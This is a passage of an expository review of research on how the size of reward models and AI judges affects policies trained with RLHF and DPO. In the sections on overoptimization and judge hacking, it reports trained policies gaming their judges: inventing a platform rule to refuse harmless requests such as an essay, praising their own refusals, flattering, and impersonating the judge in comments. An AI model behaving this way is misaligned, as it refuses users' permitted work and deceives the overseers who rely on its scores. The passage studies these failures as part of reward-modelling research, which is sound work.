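The paradox needs better evidence. The reward models that graded the finished policies were only 70–78% accurate, about the same as the most accurate ones used in training, so the grades were rough. Each task also compared several moderately accurate reward models with a single most accurate one, so even if accuracy made no difference, a moderately accurate model would usually produce the best policy by chance.

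### Varying size alone

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test of reward model size. It trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, then used each to train the same 9-billion-parameter policy. The data combined correctness labels for answers to math and coding problems with preferences between chat answers. The table shows the policy's average score with each reward model on five benchmarks of math, science, coding and general knowledge.

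| Training method | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added a modest 0.6 to 1.6 points, but reinforcement learning with the smaller one had raised the policy's score by only 1.3 to 2.4 points from its starting value of 50.7. With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model roughly doubled the gain from this stage of training.

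The gains were mainly in reasoning. With PPO and four answers per prompt, the larger reward model raised the score from 51.4 to 53.5 on MATH and from 30.1 to 32.6 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The score fell slightly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The smaller reward model had a clear advantage on the non-reasoning parts of AlignBench, a Chinese test of general answer quality. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference data.

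Hou and colleagues found that performance improved considerably more when the reward model picked the best of several answers from the policy than when it was used to train the policy. Small score differences can matter less in this kind of selection because only the order of the scores counts. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. But Hou and colleagues normalized the scores for each prompt, so small score differences probably don't explain why training helped less. They suspect errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the training methods. Scores from the reward model kept rising during training after most reasoning results had leveled off.

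Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one of about 200 billion parameters. A stronger policy may need a stronger reward model, or it may have less room to improve.

These results suggest that a small reward model can limit how much the policy gains from a given set of labels, at least for reasoning. They don't test the effect of the labeler's size, because both reward models learned from the same labels.

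### A better benchmark score and worse policies

A labeler that scores higher on a benchmark can produce worse policies. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate labelers for DPO data on RewardBench 2. A prompted Qwen3 model scored 73.1 with 32 billion parameters and 74.4 with 235 billion, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 83.9. But in early experiments, policies trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse, so the team chose the largest Qwen3 model.

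The paper gives no figures for those policies. The labelers also differ in size, training and scoring method, any of which could be the cause. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had obtained good policies by training directly against Skywork reward models, which suggests that the problem was specific to this use. Still, the problem is a reason to train a small policy on a labeler's output before relying on its benchmark score.

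The same team then kept the labeler fixed and varied how they chose pairs of answers for it to compare. The answers came from a pool written by 30 models. They trained both a policy and a reward model on each dataset. The gains below are measured over the same starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the team chose each pair | Labeler's average score, chosen and rejected (1 to 5) | Policy's gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
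| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 4.86 and 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| At random | 4.52 and 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The best and the worst | 4.93 and 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B (size rule) | 4.55 and 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The policy learned little from pairs in which both answers were excellent, even when a 235-billion-parameter model labeled them. This resembles low reward variance, except that the small gap is between the quality of the two answers in each training pair, not between the scores of the policy's own answers.

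The size rule produced the best policy and by far the least accurate reward model. But more than half of the policy's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, and the rule did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods. They attribute both weaknesses to the data's lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models.

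## WorldPM: which judgments improve as the judge grows

A judge's average score can hide large differences between kinds of judgment. In the Tülu 3 experiment, GPT-4o's labels did no better than the size rule on average, yet they produced a more truthful policy. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs and tested them on three kinds of judgment. The models got better at detecting deliberately flawed answers as both size and data increased. The larger models improved on more of the tests of recognizing correct answers. Their ability to match subjective preferences showed no clear trend.

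The pairs came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on replies. Each pair contains two replies to the same question, and the one with more net votes is the chosen answer. Most of the questions concern programming or mathematics, but what the models learned carried over to other topics. In an early trial, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics questions scored 83.3 on RewardBench, close to the 84.4 it reached when trained on questions from the whole network.

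### Three ways to decide which answer is better

| Kind of judgment | Test sets | Why one answer counts as better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw detection | RM-Bench chat, OffsetBias, LLMBar | Someone built the other answer to look good but contain an error, leave something out or miss the question |
| Correctness | MATH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (knowledge), HumanEvalPack and MBPP-Plus (code), IFEval (instructions) | It matches a known answer or passes an automatic check |
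| Subjective preference | Chatbot Arena, HelpSteer2, RMB helpfulness | Ordinary users, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred it |

The chat part of RM-Bench has 129 prompts. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), its makers created the rejected answers by inserting factual errors into answers by GPT-4o. LLMBar relies more on rejected answers that address the wrong question. Malik and colleagues used LLMBar's approach for part of RewardBench 2. In one example, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a rejected answer fluently describes the bombings' environmental effects instead.

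In an example of correctness, also from RewardBench 2, the question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer is "acute scalene". One rejected answer is that the triangle is obtuse, on the false grounds that 80° is greater than 90°.

Subjective tests have no such check. In Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two anonymous models and pick the better answer, one user asked for a concise script to copy the text of a link and preferred a very short one that can't work, because it looks for a page element that doesn't exist. WorldPM gave a higher score to the longer script, which works, and the test counts this as WorldPM's mistake.

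### What size changed

Wang and colleagues mainly report test loss, which falls as a model gives the preferred answers higher scores than the rejected ones. On all three flaw-detection sets, the loss fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the training data doubled, whatever the model's size.

Model size mattered much more for judging correctness. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six sets. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus and IFEval but got worse on HumanEvalPack and GPQA as training went on. The largest model improved on all six. On the subjective sets, loss soon leveled off or rose, and the two larger models ended up about equal.

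Wang and colleagues report exact accuracies for the two larger models after further training on each of three ordinary preference datasets, which contain about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The table averages the three results, and its last column shows the gain from size after correcting for length and formatting.

| Test set | 7B | 72B | Gain | Gain after style correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
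| RM-Bench chat (flaws) | 66.2 | 74.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| RewardBench hard chat, mostly LLMBar (flaws) | 70.7 | 77.7 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| OffsetBias (flaws) | 80.4 | 84.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (correctness) | 67.5 | 76.3 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| HumanEvalPack (correctness) | 62.5 | 70.3 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| MBPP-Plus (correctness) | 72.7 | 79.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| IFEval (correctness) | 58.5 | 64.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| GPQA (correctness) | 56.1 | 61.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
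| MATH (correctness) | 75.7 | 79.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (subjective) | 63.8 | 66.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| RMB helpfulness (subjective) | 76.6 | 78.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The correctness gains are nearly the same after the correction for style, which suggests that the larger judge really is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Much of the gain in flaw detection disappears. On RM-Bench chat, the correction raised the smaller model from 66.2% to 81.9% and the larger one from 74.0% to 82.0%. This simple correction helped the smaller judge more than a tenfold increase in size did. It was fitted to the test pairs, so these figures are probably too high, but they suggest that the larger judge's advantage at spotting inserted errors came mostly from being less influenced by style.

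### Did style hide an improvement?

Wang and colleagues suggest that their larger models became more neutral about style, while the people and models who produced the subjective labels still favored long, richly formatted answers. A better judge would then score worse on those labels because it ignores length.

The first half of this explanation has good support. Early in training, a model agreed with StackExchange voters on 82% of pairs when the longer reply won, but on only 57% when the shorter reply won. Further training improved agreement when the shorter reply won and left it about the same when the longer one did. Larger models also relied less on length.

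To test the second half, the researchers combined each judge's score difference $D$ with the style differences $Z$ between the two answers (length, lists, headings and bold text):

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

WorldPM chose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best predicted the test set's labels. This gives every judge the same chance to benefit from the labelers' taste in style. After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer2, but it still did slightly worse on GPT-4's labels.

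But extra training data still didn't help, and Wang and colleagues leave open why. The correction also barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed detailed guidelines, so style can't be the main reason those results stayed flat. The correction covers only length and formatting, and StackExchange voters may differ from other people in ways it misses.

A separate experiment further supports the style explanation. The researchers had each judge pick the best of 256 answers from a small Qwen model and evaluated the picks on two chat benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where the evaluator is told to value conciseness, the larger judge's picks were clearly better and kept improving as its training data grew to about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the evaluator is told only to choose the best answer from a human perspective, the larger judge was clearly ahead only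 after a length correction, and its picks were best after 0.6 million pairs.

### Disagreement and easy tests

Another possible explanation is that people disagree too much for a better judge to score higher. If two people agreed on 65% of pairs (an invented figure) and every pair were equally divisive, no judge could match a randomly chosen person on more than 77% of pairs. The arithmetic is the same as for the noisy human choices in the PaLM 2 experiment. The limit would be lower if some pairs were more divisive than others.

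Disagreement also makes test loss misleading. On a pair where people split 70–30, a judge that gives the popular answer a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.93. Both judges pick the same answer, so loss can rise with training even if the judge's choices get no worse.

WorldPM's accuracies of 62–68% on Chatbot Arena are not such a limit, since other judges have scored higher on the same data. Liu and colleagues report that their Skywork reward models built on Qwen3 rose from 65.3% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.6% at 8 billion, and their version built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.3%. This holds even though their training data, gathered from more than 40 public sources, may contain preferences much like those in the test.

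WorldPM's own results support this. After training on the small HelpSteer2 dataset, an ordinary 72-billion-parameter model matched 62.2% of Chatbot Arena choices, while one that had first been trained on StackExchange data matched 65.5%. The StackExchange training had taught the model something useful about these preferences, even though the loss curve was flat.

The third explanation is that the task is so easy that small models have already mastered it. This fits RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, where models of both sizes scored between 96% and 99%, but not Chatbot Arena, where there was clearly room to improve.

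To separate these explanations, a researcher could collect verdicts from several people on each pair and rewrite the answers to have the same length and formatting. If disagreement had hidden the benefit of size, larger judges should do better than smaller ones on pairs where everyone agrees. If style had hidden it, they should do better on the rewritten pairs. If the task is easy, small judges should already be near the human limit on both.

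### One evaluator's taste in stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) removed the disagreement among people by training every judge on one model's verdicts. That model was a 32-billion-parameter evaluator trained on votes for stories on Reddit, and the judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge compared new stories that a policy wrote during its training, and the policy learned from the judge's choices through DPO. The evaluator then rated the resulting policies.

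When 4-billion-parameter policies were trained with judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters that gave only a verdict, their Elo ratings averaged 1467, 1513 and 1630 over each run's best five checkpoints. At those ratings, the evaluator would prefer a story from the policy trained with the largest judge to one from the policy trained with the smallest about 72% of the time. The judge's size can therefore matter a great deal in a subjective task, at least when the standard is consistent.

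The result doesn't show that people would prefer the stories, because the evaluator that rated them had also supplied the judges' training labels. Stories could also get high ratings despite obvious faults. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line.

Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the evaluator more often on fixed pairs of stories but produced lower-rated policies in seven of eight comparisons. Increasing the size of these judges from 8 to 14 billion parameters slightly lowered their policies' rating, from 1488 to 1437. They were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

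### What WorldPM leaves untested

All the WorldPM models come from one family, Qwen2.5, and the choice of family can matter as much as size. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that among reward models of similar size, some beat those built on Llama 3, the usual choice, by up to about 14%. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen2.5 beat a 70-billion-parameter one built on Llama 3.1 at judging mathematics (71.6% against 69.9%).

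WorldPM also leaves open whether a larger judge trains a better policy, because its reinforcement learning experiments compared two reward models of the same size, 72 billion parameters, one with StackExchange training and one without. The policy trained with the StackExchange model scored higher on all eight benchmarks. Its score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on code and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, but only from 90.9 to 91.0 on AlpacaEval. The gain in creative writing is notable because the subjective test sets had shown little benefit from the same training.

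Differences in judge accuracy may also be too small to matter. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies, as long as their starting model and training prompts were similar to the policy's.

### Factuality, safety and instructions

RewardBench 2 divides judgments more finely than WorldPM does. The table shows two series of reward models, and the models within each series were trained on the same data. The Qwen3 models are from Skywork and the Llama 3.1 models are from Malik and colleagues. Guessing scores 25% on every property except ties, because there are four answers to choose from.

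| Property | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 58.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 61.7 | 69.9 |
| Ties between correct answers | 34.0 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 88.3 |
| Safety | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Staying on topic | 79.4 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 86.5 |
| Precise instructions | 40.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 41.9 |

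Factuality, mathematics and ties kept improving as the judge grew. A typical tie question asks for a color of the rainbow, and the judge should prefer every right answer to every wrong one without strongly favoring red over green. For safety and staying on topic, a few billion parameters were enough, and the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. A second pair of Llama-based models, built on Tülu 3, changed in the same direction as the first on all six properties. Malik and colleagues tried fewer training settings at 70 billion parameters, which may have lowered the large models' scores.

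Models of every size had trouble judging precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". The larger Llama model scored lower on these than the smaller one, but the difference was only four of the 160 prompts. WorldPM's larger model gained almost six points on IFEval, but it still scored only 64%, against 50% for guessing. Size may help somewhat, but a program that checks for the letter "u" would judge that instruction better than any of these models.

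A larger judge can do worse on safety. In WorldPM, accuracy on RMB's harmlessness test fell from 70.2% to 66.9% between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Before the further training, the models had become better at recognizing harmful requests but worse on harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which tests judges of AI agents, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.3 on perception and 71.2 on planning but only 22.4 on safety. The safety score is far below the 50 expected from guessing between two answers, so the mistakes were systematic. *Agent-RewardBench* attributes this to a lack of targeted training.

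### Mathematics and code, with and without an answer key

Size matters much less when the judge has the correct answer in front of it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave 16 small models a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning. Using the better of a quick verdict and a reasoned one, the Qwen3 judges scored:

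| Judge size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 76.4% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 89.0% | 89.5% |

Some of this accuracy may come from easy cases. On GSM8K, one of the mathematics sets, the two student models solved about 95% and 82% of the problems, so a judge that labeled every answer correct would score about 89%.

Code is harder to judge by reading alone. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), small models struggled, and even GPT-4-turbo often misjudged whether a function was correct, although it judged summaries of code reliably. Reasoning seems to help more than size here. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that newer reasoning models judged code much better than earlier models without reasoning, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as Qwen3-32B. On JudgeBench's coding questions, o3-mini scored 100% with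 high reasoning effort and 83.3% with low effort, though there are only 42 of these questions.

*CodeScaler* (2026) went on to train policies with code reward models of different sizes:

| Reward model | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Policy's average on code benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 8B, general-purpose | 81.5 | 29.3 |
| CodeScaler 1.7B | 78.8 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler 4B | 82.9 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 84.1 | 38.6 |

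Within the specialized series, each increase in judge size produced a better policy, for a total gain of 3.2 points. Specialization mattered more than size. The smallest CodeScaler model was less accurate on RM-Bench than the general-purpose judge nearly five times its size, but the policy trained with it scored six points higher.

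## Training hard against a small judge

The WorldPM team tested most of its judges on fixed sets of answers. But in reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers and learns to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that true quality rose at first and then fell as this optimization continued, and that the peak was higher and came later with larger reward models.

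### A large reward model in place of people

Collecting human judgments throughout training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

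The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model selects the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty.

One test question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When choosing from 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. When choosing from 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The tornado's gold score was −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model evidently scores riddles imperfectly too, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

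Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The average gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it as the policy moves away from its starting point. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several rather than deriving them, but the first, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ well. The second can't be right for very short training, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite.

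### Where the peak lies

For best-of-$n$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting it to zero gives the position of the peak, and putting that back into the formula gives its height:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The number of samples $n$ needed to reach the peak grows much more, because the KL divergence, $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The table compares two invented judges that both have $\alpha = 0.8$.

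| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold gain, $\beta = 0.2$ | Gold gain, $\beta = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 0.80 (peak) | 1.20 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 | 1.60 (peak) |

If two judges have the same $\alpha$, the gap between them is the difference in their $\beta$ multiplied by the KL divergence. A developer choosing among four answers would hardly notice which judge is better, but with 60,000 answers the second judge would give almost three times the gain.

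In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak lies at $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and its height is $\beta d^*$. Halving $\beta$ has an even larger effect here. If $\alpha/\beta$ starts at 2, the peak moves 7.4 times as far out and becomes 3.7 times as high, though the formula is probably not reliable that far out.

### What changed with size and data

In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit reward models of every size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. In best-of-$n$ sampling, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with size, and $\beta$ again fell. So a larger reward model mainly allowed the policy to be optimized further before quality declined.

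More training data also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the pattern was less clean, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger models did not need much less data to pass this threshold, though this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to the setup. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using 8,000 different ones did. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

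Policy size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that they tried only two sizes and that a closer look might reveal a trend.

They also explain why random errors can't produce the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with a judge's score of $\hat{x}$, the average true score is then

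$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, each point gained on the judge's scale adds half a point of true quality, so quality improves more slowly but never declines. Quality declines only if the judge's errors are systematic. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to errors of this kind.

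Fresh labels can reduce the damage. If a developer divides training into $k$ stretches of equal distance and retrains the reward model on new comparisons before each one, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Small reward models should benefit more than large ones because their $\beta$ is larger.

### Why the earlier experiments barely tested the judge

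Most of the experiments in which labeler size mattered little applied only weak optimization pressure. In Google's PaLM 2 experiment, a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty has the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The Google team also chose among several checkpoints, which would tend to exclude a policy that was past its peak.

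The experiments with OPT-125M and the size rule used DPO on fixed pairs, so the policy could not learn to exploit the labeler by writing new answers. Overoptimization is still possible. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods. But there the policy exaggerates patterns in a fixed set of labels rather than learning to exploit new labeler mistakes.

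Raychev and colleagues had judges compare new stories throughout training. Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones produced policies that were rated clearly better. This is consistent with the idea that judge size matters when a policy is trained hard against the judge, though Hou and colleagues saw only modest gains from a larger reward model in reinforcement learning.

A short run can also end before the policy learns to exploit the judge's weakness. Liu and colleagues, whose small judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that reasoned, the policies improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then their scores shot up, so a run stopped at step 600 would probably not have revealed a problem with the judge. One policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a platform rule that forbade them, and add a note praising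 its own refusal. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it replied that platform rules did not allow it to write essays.

### Which biases a policy finds first

In real training, a judge's biases are hard to tell apart, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added known biases one at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the scores of a 27-billion-parameter judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a certain feature. The table shows the results for training on instruction-following prompts. An odds ratio above 1 means that, early in training, the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

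| Feature that earned a bonus | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Score on an instruction-following test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The policy scored 31.7 before training, so all three biases left it worse than it started. It learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers, because ordinary improvement made that feature more common. It never learned to exploit a bonus for phrases of blessing, probably because they were too rare in answers to such prompts.

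This pattern rests on only six successful runs across two datasets. If it holds, length would be an especially easy bias to find, since longer answers often are more complete. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Wang, Hao and colleagues list other teams' reports of length bias, self-praise and flattery in recent training runs.

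A policy can also pick up its judge's style. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen policies on arithmetic problems with a Llama judge. The policies' training examples marked the final answer with "####", but the policies stopped doing this and switched to "The answer is:", a common Llama phrasing. The change is harmless in itself, but it suggests that the judge was rewarding familiar phrasing as well as correctness.

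Of these biases, the bias toward length has the best evidence of shrinking with model size. WorldPM's larger reward models relied less on length, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models trained directly on preferences also exaggerate length more. None of these experiments compares judges of different sizes on flattery or preference for their own style, so we can't assume that a bigger judge fixes those biases.

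### Language-model judges of different sizes

Wang's experiment gives the clearest numbers on judge size. Two small Qwen2.5 policies wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, and the reward was the probability the judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The judge had no answer key and could not reason before answering, and training used no KL penalty. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before this training.

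| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The larger judge in each family accepted fewer wrong answers, but size was a poor guide across families, where judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47% to 89% of them. Across all 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end of it (correlation −0.69, though with so few pairings the true value could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14).

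The best judge kept the policy from getting worse, but no judge produced a detectable gain in accuracy. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by about 5 points but produced no clear gain for the smaller policy. The smaller policy's flat result under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge may therefore not be due to the judge.

Liu and colleagues saw ratings rise and then fall, as in Gao's experiment. They trained judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to give a score without reasoning, and used them to train three policies. Most policies eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b kept falling. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and led to a higher peak, but none prevented the decline, and neither did a KL penalty.

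A judge's reasoning matters as well as its size. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, compared with a peak of 77.3% when an answer checker gave the reward. The model had learned to impersonate the judge in comments, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. When the researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than 50 words, the model learned to fool it sooner.

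A better training method can substitute for some of the judge's size. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that its method performed as well on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as ordinary training did with a 4-billion-parameter one. The total time was about the same, 84 minutes against 88, because the method needs extra computation.

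### Errors that a larger model shares

Replacing a small judge with a large one helps only with mistakes that the large one doesn't make. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models from different companies make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge built specifically to make decisions. The correlation remained when the researchers used each company's more capable models.

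Wang's results suggest that the errors left in a stronger judge are the more widely shared ones. He took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and gave them to a Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were hardly more convincing to Llama than ordinary wrong answers. Answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models worked better, closing between 7% and 36% of the gap between Llama's usual acceptance rate for wrong answers and 100%. (Some of the answers that fooled the largest judge were actually correct, and the automatic grader had misread them.)

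The fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment are more troubling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy learned them from a 4-billion-parameter judge, which had itself learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. They also fooled gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote the instructions to catch them, and GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, this doesn't show that a judge from another company would have been fooled.

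Using several judges should help most with errors that only one of them makes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a panel of judges to provide the reward during training. It cites earlier work in which a panel of smaller judges evaluated answers better than a single large one and was less biased toward any one model's style.

### Giving a small judge a rubric

A rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one prompt, can supply knowledge that a small judge lacks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with severely acidic blood. The standard formula calls for 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the safe course is to give only about 150 in the first four hours. One criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150, which a judge that knows no medicine can check.

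The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with four judges. Each judge rated answers from 1 to 10, with or without the rubric.

| Judge | Policy's score without rubrics | Policy's score with rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

Without rubrics, increasing the judge's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters added 3.4 points. With rubrics, the smallest judge did slightly better than the two larger Qwen models. The gain for the 14-billion-parameter judge was only 0.1, and the table has no error bars, so the exact order means little.

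The information in a rubric seems to matter more than the size of the model that wrote it. In separate runs, policies scored 31.9% with rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32.7% with rubrics by a 72-billion-parameter one. Rubrics by o3-mini, a stronger model, led to scores of 32.4% when it wrote them unaided and 35.9% when it could consult a reference answer.

Gunjal and colleagues trained for only 300 steps, and the advantage may disappear with longer training. When Liu and colleagues gave rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b to their 14-billion-parameter judge, the judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge.

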